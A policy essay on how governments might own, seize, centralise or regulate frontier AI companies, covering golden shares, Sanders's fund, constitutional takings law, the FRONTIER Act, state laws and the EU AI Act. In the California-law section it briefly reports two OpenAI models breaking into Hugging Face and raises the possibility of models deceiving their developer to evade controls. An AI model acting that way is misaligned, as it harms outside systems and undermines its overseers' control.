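The table runs from least to most government control. A warrant is a right to buy shares later at a fixed price. A golden share is a small or symbolic shareholding that carries a veto over specified decisions. A national project concentrates frontier AI development in one programme under government direction, regardless of who owns the assets.

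| Form | Who votes | Who gets the money | Who decides on a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warrants and non-voting shares | The other shareholders | The government, when it sells | The company |
| Public wealth fund | The fund's managers, if its shares carry votes | Citizens, through payments or public spending | The company, unless the fund has enough votes |
| Golden share | The government, on listed decisions only | The other shareholders | The company, unless the list includes releases |
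| Majority stake | The government | All shareholders, in proportion | Managers who answer to the government |
| Seizure | The government | The former owners, once, as compensation | Officials, or managers they appoint |
| National project | The companies' owners, on whatever is left to them | Contractors, through fees | The head of the project |

*Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) favours the mildest forms of government ownership. Governments would get non-voting shares or warrants in companies that benefit from public computing power, defence contracts or access to chips. A separate fund would hold them, and the returns could pay for retraining workers or for yearly payments to citizens like those Alaska makes from its oil fund. AI shares are a poorer source of yearly payments than oil, at least for now. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz,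 2026), Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing offers no prospect of dividends, so a fund could get cash from its Anthropic shares only by selling them or borrowing against them.

A golden share can be a tiny stake. In 2021 a Chinese state-backed firm bought 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and appointed one of the subsidiary's three directors. The holder's power depends on which decisions need its consent. A golden share in an AI company might cover moving the headquarters abroad or selling model weights to foreigners, but leave managers free to release models. If it also covered releases, the state could block them without buying the company.

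### Intel and US Steel

The Trump administration tried both kinds of shareholding in 2025. In August it took 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, using grants that the government had awarded to Intel but not yet paid. The government got no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters. It also got warrants for roughly another 5%, which it can use only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip factories. Intel can still sell the factories, but the warrants make selling more expensive for its shareholders.

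The US Steel arrangement was almost the opposite. The Japanese company Nippon Steel needed the president's approval to buy US Steel, and Trump gave it in June 2025 in exchange for a single golden share, which pays no dividend. While Trump is in office, he or somebody he chooses must consent before the company can move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, transfer production abroad or close certain plants. That September, US Steel planned to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois. The Commerce Secretary objected, backed by the veto, and the company dropped the plan.

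A government that wants money should copy the Intel deal. If it wants a say over AI releases, it should copy the US Steel deal, which gave Washington a golden share and cost taxpayers nothing. But Trump could demand that share because Nippon needed his approval at the time to buy US Steel. No frontier AI company was in that position in December 2026, though one could quickly be if it wanted the government to approve a merger, lift an export ban or guarantee its debts.

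### The American debate of 2026

On 5 June, Trump spoke in favour of a public "partnership" in AI companies, a position close to one that Senator Bernie Sanders, a socialist, had set out days before. Lichtenberg attributes the convergence partly to Trump's supporters, who were turning against the AI industry over jobs and copyright. Later that month, Trump described a government stake as a way to make Americans rich (Hale, *'It would make 'em rich'*, 2026). Some commentators, including Techdirt in *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026), found this hard to reconcile with the Republicans' record of calling Democrats socialists.

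Trump was more cautious by the autumn. In the Time interview published on 1 October, he said he would not nationalize the leading AI companies. Asked why the government did not take shares in them as it had in Intel, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that." According to Stan, Trump also put the government's gain on Intel at about $60 billion, nearly seven times what it had paid, and repeated that regulation could put AI companies out of business. He evidently sees a shareholding as a good investment rather than a way to control AI.

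Senator Bernie Sanders wants control as well as money. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he proposes a one-time 50% tax that the largest AI companies would pay in their own stock. The shares would carry votes, and the government would get as many board seats as the other owners. He introduced a bill on 18 June that would create a $7 trillion fund, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. A fund of that size implies companies worth $14 trillion, several times the combined value of OpenAI and Anthropic, so the bill must either reach well beyond those two or depend on enormous growth.

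Half the votes would let the government block board decisions but not make them alone, so its power would depend on which actions needed the board's approval. If every release needed approval, the government's directors could stop one by voting no. If managers could release a model unless the board voted to stop them, the government's directors would need at least one other director's vote to prevent a release.

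Moon reported in July that Sam Altman had proposed a much smaller government stake, 5% of each leading AI company. Altman had talked to Sanders in the preceding weeks, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). Including competitors made sense for Altman, because OpenAI would then lose no ground to them. Kalash thinks a company might reasonably see a few percent of its equity as political insurance, cheaper than a harsh regulation or an antitrust case.

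Anthropic did not make a similar offer. An unnamed source told Reuters in July that the company and the White House had not discussed a stake. Press reports in June had mentioned preliminary talks with both OpenAI and Anthropic about shares or profit-sharing. These accounts conflict unless any talks with Anthropic covered only profit-sharing.

Two responses on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website came from people who share the senator's aims. *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) praises both goals, democratic control and a public share of the profits, but reaches a very different conclusion about what to do. In August, Schneier and Nathan Sanders (not the senator) went further in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026). They argue that a frontier model is very expensive to train and loses its value within months,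 while Chinese and open models a few months behind are free. The companies may therefore be useful to the public and still be bad investments. If they fail, Schneier and Sanders argue, the government should turn their research into national laboratories, with researchers on civil-service pay, and run their data centres like water or electricity utilities.

The condition was not met in 2026, at least for Anthropic, which Mowshowitz calls profitable. The pay proposal also fits badly with the model that Schneier and Sanders recommend. Contractors run most American national laboratories, including Los Alamos, so that the staff need not be civil servants. The ordinary federal pay scale tops out at a little under $200,000 a year, a small fraction of what a leading AI researcher earns.

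Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute opposes all these proposals. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that competition is how people find out which technologies work, and that officials who co-own AI companies would have to choose which firms and technical approaches to support. He prefers broad taxes or rules that apply to everyone. His argument is strong against taking over a company or buying into only one, but weaker against Altman's version, because a fund that holds 5% of every leading company and cannot vote does not have to choose among them. Thierer could reply that a later president might change the fund's rules, and that newcomers and makers of free models would be left out.

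### What the shares would cost

In September 2026, OpenAI was seeking a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. A 5% stake at $1.4 trillion would be worth $70 billion, or a little over $200 for each American. Anthropic was aiming for about $2 trillion, and a 51% stake at that valuation would be worth $1.02 trillion, before any premium shareholders might demand for giving up control. For comparison, Congress authorized $700 billion for its main financial rescue programme in 2008.

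Both prices have changed since. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*, reports that investors in September offered to invest at a valuation of $1.2 trillion, while OpenAI thought it was worth $1.5 trillion. By 1 December OpenAI had cut its target to $1.25 trillion because investors were less interested than it had hoped, and had delayed its expected stock market listing to the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026). At that valuation, a 5% stake would be worth $62.5 billion.

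Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November at $83 a share, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. The offering initially raised $81 billion, according to the Irish Times' *Anthropic raises $81bn in record IPO* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) reports that extra shares and a private sale brought the total to about $119.5 billion. The shares traded at roughly $82 in late November and above $110 a week later, which raised the market price of a 51% stake by about $250 billion.

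A purchase on that scale would still not give the government control. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, explains that Anthropic separates voting power from economic ownership. One special share, held by a company set up for the founders, carries 50.1% of the votes. Another lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission, appoint most of the directors. A government that bought every other share would own essentially all of the company's economic value but lose every contested vote. OpenAI's structure has a similar effect, since a nonprofit with 26% of the stock appoints the whole board.

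A buyer would also take on the company's commitments. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, compared with $131 billion of cash before the listing. A government in control could try to renegotiate, but the suppliers include the largest American technology companies, and the government would probably need their data centres.

### What a stock market listing changes

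Now that Anthropic is listed, officials, investors and any court setting compensation can start from the closing share price. Before November 2026, officials and investors could have disagreed about the company's value by hundreds of billions of dollars. Even on 10 November, Porcaro cited a target of $1.4 trillion, while The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (2026) reported at most $1.02 trillion, though the two figures may have counted the shares differently.

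Secret deals also become harder once a company is listed, because it must promptly disclose a major agreement, while a private company can give the government warrants and tell only its investors. Listed companies must also describe political risks. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company's filing mentions "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" as possible results of its views on safety. Porcaro suggests that the filing may have left out a more dramatic risk, that the government takes the company.

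More people would oppose a seizure after a listing. The owners now include ordinary savers, some of them through index funds. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other technology companies bought about $26 billion of Anthropic shares in the private sale. Taking the company for less than its market value would hurt all these shareholders. They would have much less reason to fight a 5% government stake that came with a promise of friendlier treatment.

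### Compensation and the Constitution

The Fifth Amendment lets the government take private property for public use if it pays "just compensation". Courts usually award the market value, based on what the owner lost rather than what the government gained. They generally ignore changes in value caused by the planned taking itself, so officials could not frighten investors with the plan and then pay the lower price.

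*No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) calls for the government to take the AI companies and give their owners "$20 and bus fare". That would be lawful only if the shares were worth about that much, as they might be after a collapse.

Porcaro describes a cheaper route that might survive in court. The government could take only Anthropic's two special shares, which give their owners control but no claim on the profits. Porcaro thinks the government would owe some compensation, but possibly far less than the value of the company. Ordinary shareholders would struggle to claim anything, because the filing had already disclosed that the trust might act against their financial interests. If a judge valued control at 1% of a $1.5 trillion company, the government would pay $15 billion, less than a fiftieth of the price of a 51% stake. No court has ruled on such a case, and judges may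 well refuse to let the government separate control from the rest of the company. If Porcaro is right, founders who kept control to protect their mission also made it easier for the government to take that control.

The government would owe no compensation under Sanders's tax if it is really a tax. Courts give Congress wide freedom to tax, but the companies would argue that a law taking half the shares of a few firms is really a seizure. They would also cite the constitutional rule that Congress must divide direct taxes, other than income taxes, among the states by population. How judges would respond is very uncertain.

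A president needs legal authority to take property, even if the government pays for it. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered the Commerce Secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Congress had not authorized this, and in 1947 it had considered and rejected a power to seize plants in labour disputes. On 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Under what became the standard test, from Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, a president's power is strongest when Congress has approved an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when Congress has opposed it.

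Congress has never authorized the seizure of an AI company, so a president who took one by order alone would be in a weak legal position. A section of the Selective Service Act of 1948, which is still law, might help. It lets the president place compulsory orders for goods that the armed forces need, and take over a plant whose owner refuses to fill them. But it covers only "articles or materials" that Congress has authorized exclusively for the military or the nuclear programme, and an AI model that millions of civilians use does not fit that description well.

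A company could also win in court and still be badly damaged by the seizure. The government held the steel mills for eight weeks before the Supreme Court ruled, and it returned them in working order. An AI company might lose many of its researchers in that time.

Congress could remove the uncertainty with a statute. The Cairo Review notes that a draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for AI far beyond human ability. The phrase is more a sign of emergency planning than of intent to act.

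### Earlier American takeovers

The federal government has taken over large businesses several times since 1917.

| Case | Trigger | Form | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railways, 1917 | Wartime congestion | The president took possession; the owners kept their shares and got a guaranteed income | Congress returned the railways in March 1920 and tightened regulation |
| Atomic energy, 1946 | The atomic bomb | A civilian commission owned the nuclear material and weapons plants; contractors ran most sites | Congress opened reactors to private owners in 1954, but weapons stayed public |
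| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, 2008 | Mortgage losses | A regulator took control; the Treasury got warrants for 79.9% of each | Both were still under government control 17 years later |
| AIG, 2008 | Near-bankruptcy | The government got 79.9% of the insurer in return for an $85 billion loan | The Treasury sold its last shares in December 2012, at an overall profit |
| General Motors, 2009 | Bankruptcy | The Treasury got about 61% of the reorganised company | The Treasury sold its last shares in December 2013, at a loss of about $11 billion |

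Each takeover followed a widely recognized emergency. In the rescues, the owners could not realistically refuse. When AIG shareholders later sued, a judge found in 2015 that the government had no authority to demand shares in exchange for the loan, but awarded no damages because the shareholders' stock would have been worthless without it. An appeals court then dismissed the claims on other grounds.

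The railway case is the best precedent for a wartime takeover. Woodrow Wilson took control of the railways under a 1916 law. Most managers stayed on, under a federal director who could send trains by whichever route was free. Wages rose faster than fares, and federal operation cost the Treasury more than $1 billion. The government gave the railways back within 16 months of the armistice, although the unions wanted it to keep them.

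None of these cases involved a profitable, fast-growing research company that wanted to stay independent. The government had paid for the invention of atomic energy, so there was no private industry to seize. The rescues suggest that a takeover is most likely when a company is failing and its collapse would hurt other companies. By that standard, OpenAI is more exposed than Anthropic. Its annualized revenue was flat at about $50 billion from September to November, its quarterly results were nearly 20% below its projections, and its operating loss in the latest quarter was 24 times Anthropic's, though the two companies use different accounting, according to EconoTimes. If an AI company could not pay for the computing power it had ordered, that would also hurt the cloud and chip companies that had built for it.

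The Cairo Review lists four events that could push Washington towards hard control: a model with clearly dangerous abilities, a major training run that officials learn of too late, military dependence on a few models, and a Chinese breakthrough. By late 2026 the first and third had happened to some extent, and the government had responded with requests, contracts and export controls. It would probably try ownership only after finding those tools inadequate.

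### Whether the staff would stay

In jhallard's coercion scenario, the damage begins before anyone resigns. People stop working late, write more memos to protect themselves and reply more slowly. A government-ordered retraining job takes twice as long as usual. Then three or four important researchers leave within a month, and managers spend their time reorganising teams. Later in the scenario, the company moves "at the speed of Lockheed Martin", the defence contractor.

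An insider invented this, so it is not data, but it is plausible for a takeover of one company that has healthy competitors nearby. Compensating shareholders would make it even harder to keep staff. Many researchers own shares in their employer, and a government that bought those shares at the market price would make its new staff rich just when it most needed them to stay. To keep them, it would have to offer large new rewards, which civil-service pay would not allow.

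The evidence from Los Alamos is mixed. Scientists joined the wartime bomb project in large numbers, under military secrecy and for modest pay, because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Many senior scientists left within months of victory. The laboratory recovered over the following years, when the University of California employed the staff and the Soviet threat gave them a new reason to work there. A government that took over an AI company during a war or after a Chinese breakthrough might therefore keep more of the staff than one that acted over a contract dispute.

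A government project that absorbed every frontier company would face less competition for staff than a government that owned only one, because researchers who disliked the project could not move to a domestic rival with comparable computing power. They could still retire, join a university or go abroad, and some would refuse on principle to work for it. jhallard's warning that the lead would pass to competitors would then apply mainly to foreign competitors.

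### A shareholder that also regulates

Suppose the government owned 5% of a $1.4 trillion company, and its testers found a flaw that required a long delay. If news of the delay cut the share price by 10%, the public stake would lose $7 billion. The testers would not bear that loss themselves, but the president who appoints their superiors might care about it a good deal, as Trump's remark about the $60 billion gain on Intel suggests. A government that owned shares in only one developer would also profit from slowing down the others.

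Kalash favours public stakes but warns that companies could use them to buy political indulgence. The companies may be counting on this. To prevent it, Kalash wants a separate fund to hold the shares, rather than any ministry that regulates or buys AI. The fund should have few votes or none, and the law should rule out special treatment in procurement, antitrust cases and lawsuits over harm. He would also rule out automatic rescues, so that taxpayers do not cover losses after private investors have taken the gains.

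The government would also need to keep its confidential information about AI companies from the fund's managers. Under the June executive order, the NSA can learn what an unreleased model can do weeks before investors do. If the managers got that information, they could trade on it, and other investors would suspect them of doing so even if they did not.

The Atomic Energy Commission had no such separation, since it both promoted nuclear power and licensed reactors. By the early 1970s critics, including some of its own engineers, accused it of playing down safety problems to protect the industry. Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave licensing to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. This conflict of interest had lasted about twenty years, since Congress opened reactors to private companies.

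Kalash's safeguards make government ownership safer by making it passive, so they don't settle who decides on releases. A golden share with a veto over releases gives the state control without a financial interest in the decision, but it doesn't stop a president from using the veto for political ends.

### A national project without seizure

In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at every mental task. Such a project would not require the government to buy or seize an AI company. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, describes how control of computing power could produce much the same result.

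First the president would declare that a government AI programme was essential to national defence. Officials would use the Defense Production Act to put the programme's orders ahead of all others and to direct chips and data-centre capacity to it. Companies would keep their shareholders, offices and the models they already sold, but would no longer have enough computing power to train a new frontier model, except under contract to the programme. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks a literal reading of the act seems to allow this, but notes that its feasibility is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

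It might also be cheap. In 1918 the government ordered a steel company's entire output for the year, and a customer named Omnia lost steel it had contracted to buy at a low price. In 1923 the Supreme Court refused Omnia compensation because the government had taken the steel, not the contract. An AI company that lost its place in the queue for chips could be refused compensation for the same reason. The owner of a finished data centre would have a much stronger claim to compensation. Taking either chips or data centres would be very unpopular, since hospitals, banks and millions of other customers use the same chips to run existing models. Officials would have to leave enough capacity for them, and then check that nobody was using it for secret training.

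The best safety argument for a national project is that it could stop for six months to study a worrying result without losing ground to a domestic rival, which companies racing each other cannot do. It could also guard its models better. Hastings-Woodhouse cites RAND research that found companies may be unable to protect model weights from determined foreign states without government help.

But a single project would use one set of safety methods, and if those were wrong, no competitor would be trying others. Secrecy would shut out most of the academics and independent testers who now find faults in released models. Whoever ran the project, in practice the president, would have sole control of the most capable AI in the country. The project could also speed up the race it was meant to calm, because it would confirm to China that American AI companies are part of a national-security programme.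 The Cairo Review already warns that China may regard them that way.

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no side on whether the United States should centralise AI development, but warns that a careless project could do more harm than the present system, and proposes seven safety features. Technical staff could trigger an emergency pause and send urgent warnings directly to the leadership. The warning channel is based on a system that American intelligence agencies set up around 1959, which in its first year cut the time critical news took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one. Auditors inside the project would check how managers handled risks, and a separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage. Other staff would track foreign programmes, study how to verify an international agreement and set limits on using AI to do the research.

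Much depends on the remaining feature, a board of technical experts with statutory power to approve or reject each new training run. Most of the other features only produce information, and somebody must be able to act on it even if a president who wants to win objects. The Supreme Court has weakened such boards in recent years by widening the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies, so a president who disliked the board's decision might be able to replace its members. Therefore, the safety case for a national project is much stronger if Congress creates the project by law, with its own budget and reporting duties, than if a president assembles it in an emergency by redirecting chips, although a president could start the emergency version faster.

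## Laws that bind AI companies

A law usually outlasts the government that passed it, because repealing it takes a vote in both houses of Congress. By contrast, a president can start an emergency AI project by executive order, and the next president can end it the same way. A statute also sets out in advance what companies must do, the fines for not complying, and which court will hear an appeal. It is public, unlike the testing framework that the White House showed to selected companies in August 2026.

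A government can decline to enforce a law it dislikes. Legislators also write laws for the technology they know, and a badly chosen threshold may stay in a statute for years.

### Disclosure, audits, liability and licensing

Disclosure rules require a company to publish its safety plans and test results and to report serious incidents. Its managers still make every decision, but customers, journalists and investors can see more of what they decide.

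An audit rule requires an outsider to check whether the company followed its own safety plan. The rule may also require the auditor to judge whether the plan is good enough.

Liability makes a company pay for harm after it happens. It needs no new agency, and it gives managers a reason to act on what they privately know about their models. But a court cannot collect more than a company owns, so liability is weakest as a deterrent against the largest catastrophes.

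Under licensing, a company needs official permission before it trains or releases a model. A weaker version lets the company go ahead unless officials step in. The difference matters most when officials are slow, because the company must wait under licensing but can launch under the weaker version. Either version could give a regulator the final decision on training or release, whereas disclosure, audits and liability leave that decision with the company.

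### State laws

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed Senate Bill 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill. Steptoe, a law firm, notes that earlier proposals would have required third-party audits and a "kill switch" for certain AI. In December 2026, Senate Bill 53 was the only state law on frontier models already in force.

The law covers developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, or have started to. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties, including publishing a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. These are risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or 24 hours in some cases, and large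 ones face fines of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

California's law counts a loss of control over a model as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Two of OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, but nobody was hurt, so the law probably did not require a report unless the models had also deceived OpenAI to get around its controls.

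According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, a company can also be fined for failing to follow its own framework. This gives published promises some legal force, but it also encourages companies to make vague ones. A promise of "appropriate testing" is almost impossible to break, unlike a promise to test every model for 60 days.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's version required a yearly independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amendments of March 2026 removed the audit requirement. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that the frameworks and transparency reports the act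 requires are now identical to California's.

New York will still have the more active regulator. A new office in its Department of Financial Services, funded by the companies, can write further rules. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours. Large developers must also file a statement with the department before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, as Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* explains. Filing is a form of registration, and the company does not have to wait for approval.

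Illinois's AI safety law, signed in July 2026, includes the audit requirement that New York had dropped. It was the third law of its kind and the first to require yearly independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditors will check whether companies comply with their own standards (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026).

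| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, audits from 2028 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Outside check | None required | None required | Yearly audit | Officials may test the model |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more |
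| Power to stop a release | No | No | No | Yes, within the EU |

The American fines are tiny for companies of this size. OpenAI's revenue is about $50 billion a year, or $1 million roughly every ten and a half minutes. A European fine of 3% of that revenue would be $1.5 billion. The state laws probably work mainly by producing documents that investors, reporters and plaintiffs' lawyers can use.

### The European Union's AI Act

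The AI Act treats large models as "general-purpose" AI and requires documents from every company that offers one in Europe. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Developers of models that could do harm on a large scale must also test the models, reduce the risks, secure them against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations could do such harm.

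The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, access a model to evaluate it, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm. A company can challenge a fine in the EU's courts. Before ordering changes, the Commission may hold talks with the company and make binding any commitments the company offers, so the two sides can bargain under this statute too.

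The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. They included extra questions for the developers of the riskiest models, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). More than 30 companies received one, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). On 11 September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". It had never before publicly raised a recall in connection with particular incidents, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

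The AI Office may struggle to back up such a threat. Its unit for evaluating models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The advocacy group Pour Demain recommends having at least 160 people to supervise these models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

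The Commission also has limited power over training. It can keep an American model out of Europe, which would cost the developer a great deal of money, but it cannot easily stop a training run in Texas. A company that finds the rules too burdensome can release a model elsewhere first. The Act therefore puts Europe on the third path for its own market but does not give it final authority over the world's most capable models.

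### The fight over preemption

Companies that dislike following several states' laws want Congress to override those laws. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Republican leaders tried again that autumn (Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*).

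When that failed too, President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too burdensome. It also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws and called for a draft bill to override them. The order could not cancel a state law itself, since only Congress or a court can do that. Hochul signed the RAISE Act later the same month, and Illinois passed its law the following summer, so the order evidently did not deter either state.

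AI companies want preemption of state laws more than anything else from Congress, so legislators who want stronger rules can offer them a single national rulebook in return for duties that no state has managed to impose. If Congress preempted state laws first and wrote the rules later, it would have little left to offer. Each new state law strengthens Congress's bargaining position by making a national rulebook more valuable to the companies.

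### Bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed attempt at this trade. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in the House with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. Their first draft, in June, would have overridden state laws for three years, and a safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)).

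The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes three levels of duty in the July bill. Every developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on it and disclose safety incidents. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. Very large ones, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, must hire a licensed private verifier to judge whether their precautions are good enough.

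The bill lets companies release models without permission, but it gives the Commerce Secretary an emergency power. If the Secretary finds in writing that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary can suspend its development, release or internal use for 90 days, and can renew the order only with a new finding. The Secretary can issue a provisional order sooner, but it expires after 45 days. The company can demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court. Ignoring an order could cost $10 million a day. This power would cover training runs, which American officials didn't interfere with in 2026.

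No other federal official could restrict a frontier model by citing imminent catastrophic risk. That would somewhat limit informal direction, but the Commerce Department could still cite foreign access to a model, as it did with Fable, and officials could still call a company and ask it to restrict a model voluntarily.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has two technical problems. It lets officials raise the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, so the law could gradually stop covering dangerous models. The bill also defines adequate precautions as those that leave a model's expected benefits greater than its catastrophic risk. A developer could therefore justify a very large risk by forecasting even larger benefits, and neither estimate is easy to check.

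Other proposals give officials more power. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow models it considers too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Senate negotiators were working in September on a bill that would let Washington block unsafe models, override state laws and impose a legal duty to take reasonable precautions, known as a duty of care (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Mills reports that Democratic senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner proposed a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day.

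### What the companies propose

AI companies' positions on regulation have changed a good deal. In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models. By March 2025 OpenAI was asking for relief from state laws for companies that voluntarily cooperated with the federal government. Anthropic, which had supported California's disclosure law, moved toward stricter regulation. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that transparency is no longer enough and that government should have legal authority to "block or deter" dangerous releases.

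The full text of the Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, June 2026) is less definite than headlines about it suggested. It recommends requiring testing, publication and independent evaluation. On blocking, it offers "a range of options" and accepts that governments might begin with something lighter. The framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

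Under the main option, an agency could act if a developer had not completed the required reports, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little access, or if either the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could then fine the developer, forbid further releases until the developer fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

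Anthropic also lists ways to restrain the agency. One would require it to go to court for any remedy, and another would forbid it to act on its own assessment of the risk. If Congress adopted the second, an official convinced that a model was dangerous could not act if the paperwork was in order and the evaluator disagreed. The evaluator would have more influence over the release than the regulator. That restriction would reduce the risk that a president uses the law against a disfavoured company, which Anthropic has particular reason to fear.

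| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's main option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could stop a model | Commerce Secretary | Department of Homeland Security | An agency, perhaps only through a court |
| Reason required | Imminent catastrophic risk | The government considers the model too dangerous | A missing or poor evaluation, or a finding of significant risk |
| Highest fine | $10 million a day | $20 million a day | Rises with global revenue |
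| State laws | Overrides those on catastrophic risk | Not its subject | Override only if federal law is at least as strong as the framework |

The figure for the Kill Switch Act comes from Rep. Ted Lieu's office and applies to companies that ignore an emergency shutdown order.

### Whether regulation protects large companies

Critics argue that these laws help the companies they are meant to restrain. Compliance costs large and small companies similar amounts, so it takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. If a set of rules costs $20 million a year to follow, that is 0.04% of revenue for a company earning $50 billion but 4% for one earning $500 million. Large companies also have more lobbyists to shape the details, and a licensing office that learned its methods from them might be suspicious of companies that work differently.

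Supporters answer that the thresholds exempt small companies. Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, says it covers only a "handful of companies" (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). The lobbying over California's law also does not fit the theory well. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, Anthropic supported the bill, but two industry groups opposed it outright and three more, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless legislators amended it. Trade groups that represent large technology companies would be unlikely to oppose a law that protected their members from competition.

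The critics have stronger evidence for their claim about which laws pass. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington research organisation CSIS, found that the strictest state bills had failed while modest ones that mirror the industry's own practice became law. Complying with such laws costs the leading companies little, because they already do most of what the laws require. Even so, a disclosure rule can't keep a newcomer out of the market, whereas a licensing office could do so by being slow. Legislators could reduce this problem by setting a deadline after which a model counts as approved, but that would also let a dangerous model through whenever the office was short of staff.

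### Licensed private auditors

Governments struggle to hire people who can evaluate frontier models, so the FRONTIER Act would license private organisations as verifiers to do it. Applicants would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry and explain their methods. A verifier that concluded a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

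Under the bill, a verifier would also lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This is a sensible incentive, but it works only if failures become visible before a catastrophe, since a lax verifier could otherwise collect fees for years while nothing went wrong.

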